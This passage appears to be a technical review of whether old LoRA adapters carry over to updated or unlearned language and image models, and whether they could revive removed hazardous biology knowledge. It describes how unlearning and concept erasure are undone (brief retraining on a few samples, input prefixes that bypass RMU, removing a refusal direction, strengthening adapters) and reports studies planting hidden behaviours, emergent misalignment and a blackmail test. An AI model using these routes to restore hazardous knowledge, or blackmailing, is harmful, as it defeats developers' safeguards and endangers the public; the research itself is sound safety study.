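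Multiple-choice tests may make old adapters look better than they are. *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared ways of transferring adapters between related models, using multiple-choice science questions and translation. Copying the adapter unchanged beat the more complex methods. Multiple-choice skill transferred fairly easily, but the quality of generated text dropped substantially. How well the transfer worked depended on how similar the two models' weights were.

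The gap between formats is plausible, because a multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right option still ranks first, whereas a translation requires many choices in a row, and an early mistake affects the rest. Khan and colleagues' GSM8K result is evidence against it, since those problems require generated answers and the old adapter did very well on them, perhaps because their update was gentle. A contract summary is generated text, so a user who checks the contract adapter only with multiple-choice questions about contracts could easily overrate it.

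### How close the two models have to be

Lin and colleagues worked with full weight differences instead of LoRA adapters. They subtracted the weights of base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-following version, Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, and added the difference to base Llama 3.1 8B. This raised Llama 3.1's score on a test of following instructions from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of the developer's own Llama 3.1 Instruct. Its GSM8K score rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, below the 86.5% of Llama 3.1 Instruct.

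Adding the weight difference from Llama 3.0 Instruct raised Llama 3.1's score on harder maths problems from 19.3% to 29.9%. That is close to the 28.8% of Llama 3.0 Instruct and well below the 50.3% of the developer's Llama 3.1 Instruct. On MMLU, the combined model scored 65.1%, close to Llama 3.0 Instruct's 64.9% and slightly below the 66.8% that Llama 3.1 scored before the addition. An old weight change tends to bring the new model to about the old version's level, even when that level is lower.

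The same thing happened with languages. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish, and the fine-tuned model scored 43.2% on a translated MMLU. Adding that change to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised its score from 27.7% to the same 43.2%. In Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored higher than the fine-tuned older model, the transfer lowered its score from 33.0% to 32.3%.

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from different points in training. They fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same maths data and added each weight change to the other checkpoints. The table shows the last checkpoint's GSM8K accuracy after each addition. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from a long first stage of training on general web text, and checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a short second stage with more specialised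 text.

| Weight change learned at | Training steps at that point | Accuracy of checkpoint 5 with it added |
|---|---|---|
| No change added | – | 65.5 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 300,000 in stage 1 | 19.6 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 600,000 in stage 1 | 17.3 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 929,000 in stage 1 (its end) | 70.3 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 6,000 in stage 2 | 77.1 |
| Checkpoint 5 itself | 12,000 in stage 2 (its end) | 75.5 |

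A weight change learned on the neighbouring checkpoint worked as well as one learned on the target model itself. A weight change from the early checkpoints removed most of the model's maths ability, so a badly matched change can damage existing skills.

Lin and colleagues explain this by linear connectivity. Two sets of weights are linearly connected if every blend along the straight line between them still performs well. Such models sit in the same low-error region, so a change that helps one is likely to help the other. The number of training steps between two models is again a poor measure of how far apart they are, and changes in the data and the weights matter more. Checkpoints 3 and 5 are only 12,000 steps apart, yet the change from checkpoint 3 gave about half the gain of retraining.

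In both the workshop paper and the OLMo 2 results, adapters transfer better when the two models' weights are similar. Neither gives a similarity threshold that a user could apply to a new model, and a measure of similarity over the whole model may miss a large change in the few matrices a particular adapter depends on.

### Beliefs trained into a base checkpoint

Most of the experiments so far concern skills such as tagging films or solving maths problems, but the removed biology is knowledge. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for knowledge. Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on the base model and added them to the finished assistant, which they call grafting.

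This is like applying an old adapter to an unlearned model, except that the model changed through post-training instead of unlearning. For comparison, adapters were also trained directly on the assistant.

Their training material was synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company reports, that treat a made-up claim as true. In one experiment they used five false claims and Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives their scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Capability is an average over tests of knowledge, instruction following and tool use. Preference coherence, which fine-tuning often damages, measures how decisively the model chooses between pairs of items from a list of 500.

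| Qwen3-14B assistant | Belief in the false claims | Capability | Preference coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Adapter trained on the base model | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |
| Adapter trained on the assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 30.6 |

The adapter from the base model carried over 72 of the 83 points of belief that direct training achieved, about 87%, and did much less damage. The weaker belief doesn't fully explain the milder damage, because when Nutter and colleagues stopped the direct training early, at a belief score of 84.2, capability had already dropped to 66.3 and coherence to 33.1. They hypothesize that training on the assistant interferes with what post-training had put in place, while an adapter trained on the base model never interacts with it.

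### Facts carry over better than behaviour

In a larger experiment, Nutter and colleagues gave the models hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves and pushing animal welfare. Because the documents mentioned invented companies and products, the researchers could test separately whether the assistant believed these were real and whether it acted as the documents described. To measure belief, they asked whether an invented thing was real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real". To measure behaviour, they had another model grade the assistant's replies to 200 prompts.

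Belief carried over completely. On Qwen3-14B, the belief score was 98.1 with adapters trained on the base model and 95.1 with adapters trained on the assistant. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were 97.8 and 94.8. Behaviour carried over less consistently. The Qwen scores were close (53.6 and 60.9, against 24.5 with no adapter), but on Llama the base-model adapters reached only 42.5, against 74.6 for adapters trained on the assistant and 27.2 with no adapter, so they kept about a third of the effect.

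An old adapter loaded onto an unlearned model might still supply facts it learned, even when the model shows little of the behaviour the adapter was trained to produce. So a user can't assume the adapter has stopped supplying those facts just because it no longer does its job.

The adapters also changed the model's answers on an unrelated topic. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being a real person. This rose to 55% with adapters trained on the assistant and to 25% with adapters trained on the base model, although the training documents were about invented companies. An adapter about contracts could therefore plausibly disturb a block on biology, though that would not necessarily bring back any biology knowledge.

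Nutter and colleagues tested whether one adapter keeps working through several rounds of post-training, using OLMo-3-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each round. An adapter trained before any post-training kept working on every later checkpoint. Its behaviour score on the final version of the ordinary assistant was 42.4, compared with 57.0 for an adapter trained on that version. On the version trained to reason at length, the scores were 51.0 and 55.1. They also tried the method on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The behaviour carried over about as strongly as with direct training, but they tested only one behaviour in one training run.

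### An adapter that seems to do nothing

One set of adapters appeared not to transfer at all. Nutter and colleagues wanted to reproduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data were conversations between a user and an assistant. Adapters trained on the Qwen3-14B assistant produced misaligned answers to eight harmless questions 15.0% of the time after medical training and 17.0% after financial training. Adapters trained on the base model with the same data did so 0.13% and 0.0% of the time.

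They then strengthened the adapters by multiplying the adapter change by a constant. At three times the normal strength, the medical adapter from the base model reached 15.8%, and at two and a half times, the financial one reached 12.2%, while between 87% and 92% of the answers stayed coherent. The adapters were not undertrained. The B matrices of the financial adapter were slightly larger than those of its counterpart trained on the assistant, and training for three passes over the data instead of one still gave no effect at normal strength. The adapters had learned the tendency, but it appeared in the changed model only at higher strength.

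Nutter and colleagues saw this mismatch only with conversation data, while adapters trained on documents worked at normal strength. Most adapters that people share probably come from conversations or instructions, so many old adapters might show the weaker response. The preferred weights of 1.4 to 1.9 in *ReLoRA* are consistent with this. A user who finds a contract adapter weak on the autumn release may likewise turn up its strength, which amplifies every side effect along with the skill.

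### What happens to knowledge added after an update

Nutter and colleagues also studied the order of training steps. They used Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on documents describing good values and then post-trained. In a test scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, it did so in 31.5% of cases after the first stage of post-training, compared with 37% for a control that never saw the documents. Post-training had removed most of the benefit. When Nutter and colleagues instead added the weight change from the document training to the post-trained control, the blackmail rate was 1.2%.

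The weight change here covered all the weights, so it was not a LoRA adapter, but the order of changes should matter for adapters too. Post-training reduces an effect already in the model but cannot reduce one added later. Unlearning would likewise not remove facts that a virology adapter stores in its own matrices.

One gap in the grafting experiments, for the biology question, is that they used false claims the models had not held before, so the adapters had to store them. An old adapter trained on facts that the original model already knew may have stored far fewer of them. Good transfer of invented claims therefore shows that an adapter can carry knowledge, but doesn't show how much a typical old adapter contains.

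Second, ordinary post-training was not aimed at suppressing the invented claims. Nutter and colleagues suspect that grafting works because learning from documents and general post-training hardly interact. They expect it to have limits where later training depends on a behaviour being present, such as training that suppresses a model's habit of cheating on its rewards. Unlearning is of that type, since it starts from a model that has the knowledge and trains against that knowledge. Nutter and colleagues leave combining several adapters to future work, so their results provide little evidence about stacking.

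### Adapters for models of another shape

All of this assumes that the old adapter loads, which it doesn't when the new version's layers differ in size or number. Researchers have devised ways to convert adapters for such models. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) finds the strongest directions of each weight matrix in the old and new models, fits a linear map between the two sets, and projects the adapter's change through it. The conversion needs no training data and takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

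Across four question-answering tests and four models, converted adapters improved accuracy by an average of only 0.85% of the starting score, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained on the new model. Because even training on the new model helped so little, it is hard to tell a successful conversion from one that does nothing. On one test with Gemma-2-2B, the converted adapter did not change accuracy.

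*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method, ProLoRA, mainly for image generators. It splits the adapter's change into a part that lies along directions the old model's matrix already uses and a part that lies outside them, then projects each part onto its equivalent in the new model. In a test that moved adapters for particular objects from one image model to a smaller related model, similarity to the reference images was 0.352 without an adapter, 0.475 with the adapter copied to matching layers, 0.501 with ProLoRA and 0.539 with an adapter trained on the smaller model, so most of the benefit came from copying.

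*LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same group, restricts training to rescaling directions that the base matrix already has. The transferred adapter acts only in layers where the two models' directions are similar enough. Because the method constrains training, it can't help with ordinary adapters that already exist.

Converting adapters from one model generation to another can also fail badly. Chen and colleagues used a published mapping to convert personal film-tagging adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini scored 8.9% with the converted adapters, compared with 26.3% with no adapter.

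The contract adapter already loads onto the unlearned model, so it needs none of these methods. The workshop comparison suggests that converting it would probably do worse than loading it as is.

### What to expect on an unlearned model

The measured changes from unlearning are small for most methods, so an unlearned model usually stays close to its original. It also has the same position encoding and starts from the same weights. In these respects it is more like the neighbouring OLMo 2 checkpoints, or the gently updated Mistral-7B, than the Qwen refresh, after which the film-tagging adapters lost half their value. The contract adapter should therefore keep most of its skill, with somewhat more risk for written summaries than for multiple-choice answers. Unlearning that moves a model far from its original would be an exception.

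The adapter's topic probably matters as well. Because RMU mainly changes the activations on hazardous text, an adapter trained on contracts would receive nearly the same inputs as in training. On a virology paper, a virology adapter would receive familiar inputs in the first few layers and badly altered ones in the layers after the edit. It could still encode the facts but fail to produce them in the output, at least at normal strength. With NPO, which changes the later layers most, more of the adapter's layers would receive familiar inputs. Nobody has tested either prediction.

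An old adapter isn't safe just because it still works well on an updated model, since a virology adapter that carries over well is the one most able to supply its own facts. The studies in this section measured either how well adapters did their own tasks on the updated models or how strongly the models retained what the adapters had taught them. None used an update designed to oppose what the original model knew, so none could show whether an adapter brings such knowledge back.

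## Why training on an unlearned model revives knowledge, and how an old adapter differs

Many researchers have trained an unlearned model a little further and tested whether the removed knowledge came back. It usually did, often after training on material that contained none of it. In several of these experiments the extra training produced a new adapter, so they are the closest evidence available for language models. The contract adapter differs from these because its user trained it before the unlearning.

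### Recovery after brief training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, started from three versions of Zephyr-7B that scored only a little above chance on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The first was the published RMU model. They unlearned the second with NPO and used direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary safety method, to train the third to refuse hazardous questions. They then trained new LoRA adapters on each version, using small samples of text. The table shows the effect of ten samples from the retain set.

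| Version of Zephyr-7B | Biology score before (%) | After ten retain samples (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% |

General ability fell by less than two points, and a thousand samples restored the full score for all three. Ten samples can't teach a model the answers to 1,273 questions about dangerous biology, so most of the answers must still have been in the weights. The retain set covers general biology, so the samples contained no hazardous facts but were still related to the subject. RMU was also easier to undo than refusal training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge.

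Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. By this standard, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the weights would look the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true year been 1949. To estimate how much information remains, they split the unlearned facts into five parts, trained the unlearned model on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts with little in common, such as the years of separate historical events, so that learning four parts would not help a model guess the fifth.

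The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term. After training on the four parts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original scored 65% on four-choice questions, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 57%, which recovers about 80% of the original's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

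Their results also suggest that unlearning removes facts learned in a later fine-tuning phase more completely than facts learned in main training. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors in such a later phase, so TOFU may overstate how well unlearning would hold up for biology.

Training on loosely related text can also revive unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and was then trained on machine-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions contained general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, but the model reproduced the unlearned passage.

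### Comparison with a model that never had the data

Recovery is better evidence of leftover knowledge if the same training doesn't help a model that never had the knowledge. Retraining a large language model for this check is too expensive. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran the check on small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained networks to sort photographs into classes such as "airplane", unlearned 500 of the photographs with a range of methods, and trained another network from scratch without those 500.

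Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated on atypical pictures, because a network can recognise an ordinary photograph of an airplane without having trained on it, which leaves nothing to recover. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the atypical pictures to around 50%. Further training on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures, raised it to nearly 100%, while the network trained from scratch stayed at about 50% after the same treatment. The recovery was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retain set with pictures the network had never seen, so part of the effect seems to depend on returning to the original training material.

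The same check can be done on language models with TOFU, because its facts are invented. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B models further after unlearning. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the fraction of an answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. The figures are averages over three forget-set sizes.

| Model | Before further training | After training on the retain set | After training on both sets |
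|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The model that never had the facts gained almost nothing, even when the extra training included the forget set. The training was too short to teach the facts from scratch, yet it raised the RMU model's score from 0.105 to 0.742, so the RMU model must have kept most of them.

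### Do distance and connectivity predict recovery?

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that predict which unlearned models resist relearning. One was the size of U, the distance between the original and unlearned weights. Models whose weights had barely moved recovered the knowledge easily, while those whose weights had moved far resisted better. The other was linear connectivity, tested by measuring accuracy at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. For the network trained from scratch, accuracy collapsed partway along this line. For the easily revived models it didn't, so they could move back towards the original without their performance getting worse. Distance was the more reliable predictor. One method was designed to create a collapse along the line and did, but it left the weights close to the original and resisted relearning less well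 than methods that moved them further. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

The distance result carries over poorly to language models. Chen and colleagues compared 30 unlearned Llama models, using a rank correlation in which −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with less recovery. The correlation for distance was −0.36 overall. For the larger model alone it was −0.17, and slightly positive when they left out their own unlearning method. Their alternative score, which measures whether U falls on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, reached −0.78. But they say it ranks gradient ascent, NPO and RMU only coarsely, so it gives developers little help in choosing among these methods.

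*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that many unlearned models lie in connected low-error regions. Models in the same region can still differ substantially on privacy tests, so connectivity alone doesn't show what a model retains. The paper also reports that forgetting progresses unevenly along the path from the original model to the unlearned one. That would fit a threshold, where a small weight change has no effect and a slightly larger one restores the knowledge.

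### The subject of the training text and its form

If recovery depends on the topic of the extra training, a contract adapter is less of a worry than a virology adapter. Yoon and colleagues found that topic matters less than it had appeared to in an earlier benchmark, BLUR. There, text closer to the forgotten subject brought back more, but the closer sets were also larger, so a single pass over them meant more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training instead of climbing steadily. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. Recording the best score may understate the advantage of related text, because chance fluctuations raise the best score, and they matter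 most for sets with little real effect.

Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to compare the effects of shared subject and shared sentence form. The forgotten questions asked for an author's full name. One training set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same sentence pattern, but of authors the model was meant to remember. Similarity of form to the forgotten questions, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, was about twice as high for the second set (0.45 against 0.23). That set brought back more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, it restored names within a few training steps, while the questions about the same authors restored nothing.

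Yoon and colleagues explain this through gradients. In the unlearned model, training on text of the same form pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would. However, the name questions came from the retain set, and the model had learned their answers in its original training. Familiarity may therefore account for some of the effect, as it seemed to with the photographs.

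### How sound the recovered answers are

A small, informal replication in 2026 trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These problems are further from biology than WMDP's retain set. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. Two of the versions include ILU, an extra term intended to help unlearning survive later training. The IDK-AP method teaches the model to say that it doesn't know.

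| Unlearning method | Biology before (%) | Biology after (%) | Recovered share | Change on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92% | −3.3 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61% | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48% | −1.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37% | +2.4 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14% | −6.2 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59% | +29.8 |

Scores rose for all six models, but the GradDiff result is weak evidence about biology. That model was so damaged that the maths training also raised its general knowledge score by 30 points. For the other five, general knowledge scores fell or barely changed.

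The replication also checked the models' written reasoning, mostly after a different intervention that removed one direction from the model's activations. Among questions that this intervention turned from wrong to right, the reasoning supported the answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In the rest, the explanation either gave no support for the chosen answer or contradicted it. Even on questions that the models answered correctly both before and after, the reasoning was sound only 60% to 63% of the time, so some of the incoherence comes from the unlearning itself. A smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern, though the person doing it knew which model wrote each answer. Multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate how much usable knowledge returns. The two NPO models produced incoherent text, so their gains are even weaker evidence of recovered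 knowledge.

### New adapters on erased image models

Image generators offer a similar test, since developers also erase concepts from them and users share many adapters for them. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took Stable Diffusion models from which nudity had been erased, each by one of nine methods, and trained new LoRA adapters on a few pictures of it. The original model produced flagged images for all test prompts. With the ESD method, the rate rose from 20% after erasure to 68% with the adapter, while with SalUn it rose only from 1% to 9%.

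Polowczyk and colleagues call quick recovery short-term forgetting and slow recovery long-term forgetting. Some of the long-term cases look more like damage than forgetting. One method stayed at 0%, but its ordinary images were far worse than the original model's.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, used six methods to erase Van Gogh's style, then trained new adapters on pictures in that style. Their own method kept the style out of 99% of images before this training and out of none afterwards. Four other methods kept it out of only 1.5% to 18.5% of images after the training. Only AdvUnlearn still kept it out of most images, 72.5%, down from 92%.

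The location of the edit may explain the exception. AdvUnlearn alters the part of the system that processes the prompt, while the new adapters changed only the part that generates the image. An adapter for a language model might similarly fail to undo an edit in layers it doesn't cover, although it can still change the signals that reach them.

Neither image study shows how much of the knowledge the adapters revived and how much they added, because both studies trained the adapters on the erased concept and neither included a model that had never learned it.

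### Why the extra training works

One explanation is that further training weakens the suppression. Unlearning rarely affects only forget-set text. In tests by Łucki and colleagues, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's general score from 58.1% to 57.1%, and NPO lowered it to 52.1%. If the suppression makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, training on that text will reduce the error by weakening the suppression, even without any forget-set text.

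The effect on a LoRA adapter follows from its training rule. Let x be the input to a layer, and let g be the direction in which a change to the layer's output would raise the error fastest. Write c for the scaling factor α/r and η for the step size. One step of simple gradient descent changes the adapter's matrices by

ΔB = −η c g (Ax)ᵀ

ΔA = −η c Bᵀ g xᵀ

B starts at zero, so its columns are sums of g vectors, and the adapter learns to write in the directions of the errors. This is only approximate with common optimisers, which rescale individual entries. If an RMU model adds a little of its junk vector to its activations on ordinary text, g has a component along that vector, and training writes the opposite into B. Nothing adds the vector in the original model, so training there doesn't single it out. Because RMU's vector is random, an unrelated direction in a layer with 4,096 outputs would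 typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with it (one divided by the square root of 4,096).

The x in the second formula also matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, training can move a weight only if the training text activates its input. An edit confined to inputs that only forget-set text activates would therefore survive training on other text. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU evidently don't confine their edits that strictly.

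The other explanation is that the suppression is fragile. Wang and colleagues inferred from their loss plots that it may hold only within a narrow region of weight space, so that almost any sufficiently large change to the weights breaks it. Recovery after training on "Lorem ipsum" fits this explanation, since knowing biology has no obvious use in predicting filler text.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for old adapters. If training has to counteract the suppression, an old adapter won't have learned to do so, because it was trained before unlearning. If any sizeable change to the model is enough, an old adapter may work as well as a new one.

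The evidence leans towards the first explanation but doesn't settle it. In the GSM8K replication, removing random directions from the models' activations, instead of the direction linked to the forget set, produced no significant recovery. Rounding the image classifiers' weights did not restore the forgotten pictures either. But removing a random direction may be too small a disturbance to test fragility. In some language models, rounding alone does bring knowledge back, perhaps because it erases U.

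### What an old adapter lacks

Nobody has compared old and new adapters on an unlearned language model, so the rest of this section is inferred from the results above and from how adapters learn.

Let D be the change made by an old adapter, and let a new adapter trained on the same data be D + R, where R is whatever training on the unlearned model altered. Suppose the user's ideal is the original model with the old adapter, W₀ + D. The two combinations miss it by

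old adapter: (W₀ + U + D) − (W₀ + D) = U

new adapter: (W₀ + U + D + R) − (W₀ + D) = U + R

The old adapter leaves the whole unlearning change, U, in place. With a new adapter, R may cancel part of U, and the experiments suggest that it often cancels or bypasses the part that matters. In a study of version updates, R is the error from not retraining the adapter. On an unlearned model, R is the term that would undo the unlearning, so leaving it out should usually protect against that. R also contains chance differences between training runs, and knowledge can return without any cancellation if D itself carries it or shifts the activations.

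The contract adapter was trained on an unrelated task, so its training didn't push it to weaken a block on biology, and the inputs that shaped A came from contract text. But A still contains its starting values, so the adapter will respond somewhat to biology text and could disturb the block by chance. The biology score will most likely barely change.

The 92% recovery after maths training on the RMU model shouldn't be used to predict the effect of an adapter trained on the original model, because the maths training took place with the suppression active. The same replication also trained the original Llama model on GSM8K as a control. Adding the resulting weight change to the RMU model would have directly compared an old change with a new one, but the replication didn't report this test.

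**The forgotten subject.** An old virology adapter is the most likely to bring knowledge back, and for some unlearning methods it could rival a new one. Unlearning by task vectors gives the clearest case. If T is the weight change from fine-tuning on the forget set and the developer subtracts a multiple k of it, then U = −kT. An old adapter trained on similar text from the same starting weights will have a D close to T, if its rank allows. Then

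U + D ≈ −kT + T = (1 − k)T

and at k = 1 almost nothing of the unlearning remains. Gradient ascent, being training in reverse, gives a weaker version of the same effect. RMU is different because it steers towards a random vector, which the adapter has no reason to oppose.

Even with RMU, a virology adapter may restore something. Training on facts that the original model already half knew can easily lower the error by strengthening the model's use of what it has stored. The stronger signal might get past a block that stopped the original one. Deeb and Roger found that training on some facts brought back others, and this result could extend to old adapters in the same way. But the result could also depend entirely on training while the facts are hidden, because training the model to answer the first four parts then means undoing whatever hides them.

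Many shared adapters train general chat behaviour, such as following instructions or answering more freely, and their effect is harder to predict. If unlearning taught the model to refuse questions about a subject, an adapter that makes it more willing to answer could remove much of the effect. The replication found evidence against this for RMU with ILU. Removing the model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score didn't recover, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

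Chat data also consists mostly of questions and answers, like many forget sets. The TOFU experiments on sentence patterns may not mean that this similarity makes chat adapters riskier, because they measured training on unlearned models, and the gradient alignment that explains their results might not exist in the original model. A chat adapter's training data may also include some text on the forgotten subject, and the adapter can raise a multiple-choice score just by getting the model to answer in the expected format. A higher score would therefore be harder to interpret with a chat adapter than with the contract adapter.

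### How the argument could fail

The argument that old adapters are safer assumes that the suppression survives weight changes not aimed at it. This is least certain for unlearning methods that barely alter the weights. An adapter may well change the weights more than NPO does. If fragility is the right explanation, an old adapter that is large compared with U might break the suppression by accident. Turning up the strength of a weak adapter makes this more likely.

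Changing the input can also be enough to get past RMU. Łucki and colleagues found text prefixes that raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9% without changing any weights. They designed the prefixes to stop the model from recognising hazardous text and tuned them on six benchmark questions. An adapter in the early layers could have a similar effect if it happened to change the features that the edited layers respond to. It wouldn't be trained to do that, but a developer can't rule it out for every shared adapter.

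The difference between an old adapter and a new one also disappears once someone trains the old one further on the unlearned model. A user who finds that the contract adapter has lost some quality on the autumn release may briefly train it further on contracts to restore it. The suppression is active during that training, and in the experiments on Zephyr-7B, ten samples were enough to bring back most of the biology score.

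## Erasing changes added to models that were already fine-tuned

Loading the contract adapter onto the autumn release gives the same weights as adding the autumn unlearning change to a spring model that already has the adapter. Researchers can therefore study how old adapters behave without an unlearned release, by training an erasing change on one model and adding it to a fine-tuned version of that model. Most such work uses image generators, because users share many fine-tuned versions of the same model and repeating the erasure for each one is expensive.

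### A one-dimensional eraser for Stable Diffusion

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced a small eraser called SPM for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They insert it into the layers of the U-Net, the part of the model that turns noise into a picture step by step. Each layer then computes

y = Wx + (v_regᵀx) v_sig

The weight matrix W stays frozen, and SPM adds v_sig v_regᵀ x to the layer's output. The vector v_sig sets the direction of this change, and v_reg determines how strongly an input x triggers it. Because the matrix v_sig v_regᵀ has rank one, SPM is in effect a rank-1 LoRA adapter trained to erase a concept. Training moves the output for the target concept towards the output for a substitute, usually an empty prompt, while keeping the outputs for other concepts close to the original model's.

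Lyu and colleagues trained erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and plugged them, without further training, into version 1.5 and the popular community models Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. If D is the difference between the weights of one of these models and those of version 1.4, the combined weights are W₀ + D + U. Unlike the change from a LoRA adapter, D can affect every weight in the model.

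They report that the concepts disappeared while other pictures stayed consistent. Their evidence is sample images, with no scores for the community models, so the share of pictures that stayed erased is unknown. They scored only the original model, where erasure was already incomplete by one measure. After they erased Snoopy from version 1.4, an automatic classifier labeled 20% of the pictures as the substitute rather than Snoopy, up from 0.6% before.

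The samples from the community models also show traces of the erased concept. With a cat eraser, cats either vanished or turned into people, and the people often had cat ears. Lyu and colleagues suggest that these models associate cat ears more with humans than with cats.

The nudity eraser's samples look successful on Chilloutmix, a model tuned towards such content, but Lyu and colleagues also show a failure on community models, where the eraser clothed the characters only at double strength. Their nudity settings for the original model already include double strength, so the failure may come from too low a setting rather than from the move to another model. If the community models did weaken the eraser, this would resemble applying an old virology adapter to the unlearned model, because in both cases the fine-tuning pushed towards the material the developer wanted gone.

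### Strength that depends on the prompt

Unlike an ordinary unlearned release, SPM compares each prompt with the name of the erased concept before generating a picture, and multiplies the eraser's term by a strength γ, normally between 0 and 1. γ is the larger of two similarities. The first is how close the whole prompt is in meaning to the concept, and the second is the fraction of the concept's word pieces that appear in the prompt. A long description of a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh" scores only 0.46 on the first measure, but the second raises γ to 1 because the prompt contains the name.

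A developer who merges an unlearning change into published weights has no such control, because the change acts at the same strength on every prompt. Moving the calculation of γ into separate software wouldn't help, since a user running the model on their own computer could leave that software out.

Lyu and colleagues tested erasing Mickey Mouse from version 1.4 with and without the prompt-dependent strength. Erasure was stronger without it: 35.1% of the Mickey pictures were classified as the substitute, compared with 13.5% with it. But pictures of other characters also changed more. For Snoopy, a standard measure of the distance between the original and erased models' images rose from 31.3 to 50.3. The prompt-dependent strength therefore limits side effects but doesn't make erasure stronger. A merged eraser might hold up at least as well on a community model as SPM did, but it would probably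 do more damage to everything else, and the published samples aren't enough to measure how much.

They also added erasers for Mickey and SpongeBob to the one for Snoopy. The classifier then labeled 25.8% of Snoopy pictures as the substitute, up from 20.1% with the Snoopy eraser alone. These erasers didn't undo one another, but they all had the same purpose, and adapters that users train for unrelated tasks might behave differently.

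### Replacing the text encoder

In Stable Diffusion, a separate text encoder converts the prompt into numbers for the U-Net. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) edits only the encoder. Putting an encoder edited to erase the Eiffel Tower into the community model DreamShaper removed the tower from the sample picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes more generally that an encoder with a concept erased can be moved to any image model that uses the same kind of encoder.

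This is weaker evidence about old adapters than it first appears, because the experimenter replaces the community model's encoder and so discards any fine-tuning the encoder had received. U and D are then in different components and are never added together in the same matrix. The closest case for language models is an attention-only adapter on an RMU model.

### Erasure by task vectors

Task vectors, unlike SPM, apply a fixed change to the weights. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion on pictures of the concept they wanted to remove, such as Van Gogh's style. They then subtracted k times the resulting weight change T from the original weights. All the pictures had empty captions, so the change isn't tied to the concept's name.

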